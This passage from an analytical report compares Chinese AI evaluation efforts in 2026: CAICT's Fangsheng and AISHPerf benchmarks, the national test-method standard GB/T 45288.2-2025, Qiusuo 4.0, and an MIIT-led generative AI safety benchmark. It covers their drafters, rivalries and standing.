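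CAICT took a similar approach in June 2026, when it released a test for agents that maintain AI computing clusters, part of a separate benchmark family called AISHPerf. The company Infinigence supplied nearly ten billion maintenance records, from which experts drew 103 test cases, according to 科技日报's *中国信通院发布AI Infra运维领域首个评测基准* (2026). Infinigence also gave technical support and will help CAICT and Tsinghua University improve the test. An obvious safeguard would be to exclude a supplier's own items when scoring its model. CAICT's January report discusses cheating by developers but proposes no such rule for companies that help write the questions.

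### Which benchmark is the national one?

Fangsheng can arguably be called a national benchmark because a state institute built it, but it is not a national standard, and by late 2026 it had official rivals.

GB/T 45288.2-2025, the standard from SAMR and SAC, originated in the national information technology committee, TC28. The China Electronics Standardization Institute is first on its list of more than 70 drafting organisations, and the Shanghai AI Lab is second. The list also includes all six companies from the standardisation team that the lab led in 2023, so the standard almost certainly grew out of that team's work. CAICT is not listed, but two of Fangsheng's founding partners, BAAI and Tianjin University, are. The individual drafters include Deyi Xiong (熊德意), one of the Tianjin researchers who had studied memorisation in Chinese models.

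The drafters said they wrote the standard because over a hundred models and rankings were on offer and users struggled to judge products. CAICT's supporters could have given the same reason for Fangsheng. The standard requires testers to use at least 200 items for each ability, run the test three times and average the results. Repeating the test evens out variation in a model's answers but doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having only 200 questions, which is nearly 7 points by the formula above. Testers must also update their data regularly. Because GB/T 45288.2 sets a procedure but no specific questions, Fangsheng could comply with it and remain a separate benchmark.

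Qiusuo (求索) is a closer rival. Version 4.0 came out on 13 October 2026, and the state broadcaster CCTV called it a benchmark system for national AI standards in a story carried by 新京报, *“求索”4.0上线！国内首个人工智能全产业链评测基准发布* (2026). It has 16 testing tools for hardware, models and agents, safety, and uses in industry. Bao Wei of the China Electronics Standardization Institute presented its purpose, and the same name (鲍薇) appears among the drafters of the national standard GB/T 45288.2. The institute therefore seems to have led the writing of that standard and taken a leading part in the benchmark. It has released light versions of some tools as open source, so companies can repeat part of the testing themselves.

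CCTV also called Qiusuo the first Chinese benchmark for the whole AI industry. That is true only if a single system must cover everything, because CAICT already had Fangsheng for models and agents, AISHPerf for hardware and software, and the AI Safety Benchmark.

The third competitor comes from CAICT's own ministry. The MIIT-led National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre began recruiting companies and experts to build a safety benchmark for generative AI, the South China Morning Post reported after June 2026. The centre planned to cover 31 risks and six qualities: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. It argued that current frameworks could not meet complex governance needs. By then CAICT had been publishing safety results for more than two years, including on several of the same subjects. The newspaper reports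 no criticism of CAICT by name, but the ministry evidently saw room for a second safety benchmark.

| System | Who is behind it | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fangsheng | CAICT and AIIA | Benchmark in use since 2024; not a national standard |
| GB/T 45288.2-2025 | SAMR and SAC; China Electronics Standardization Institute first among the drafters | National standard for test methods, with no fixed questions |
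| Qiusuo 4.0 | China Electronics Standardization Institute, judging by its spokesperson | Benchmark presented as part of the national standards system |
| Generative AI safety benchmark | National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, led by MIIT | Recruiting partners |

CAICT has sought official standing for its methods in other ways. In January 2026, it said it had published the first international standard for benchmarking large models. It also listed a draft standard on general requirements for such benchmarks among the priorities of MIIT's AI standards committee. The draft's number ends in YD, the code for communications industry standards, which rank below national ones. A companion standard on methods for safety benchmarks was still a proposal.
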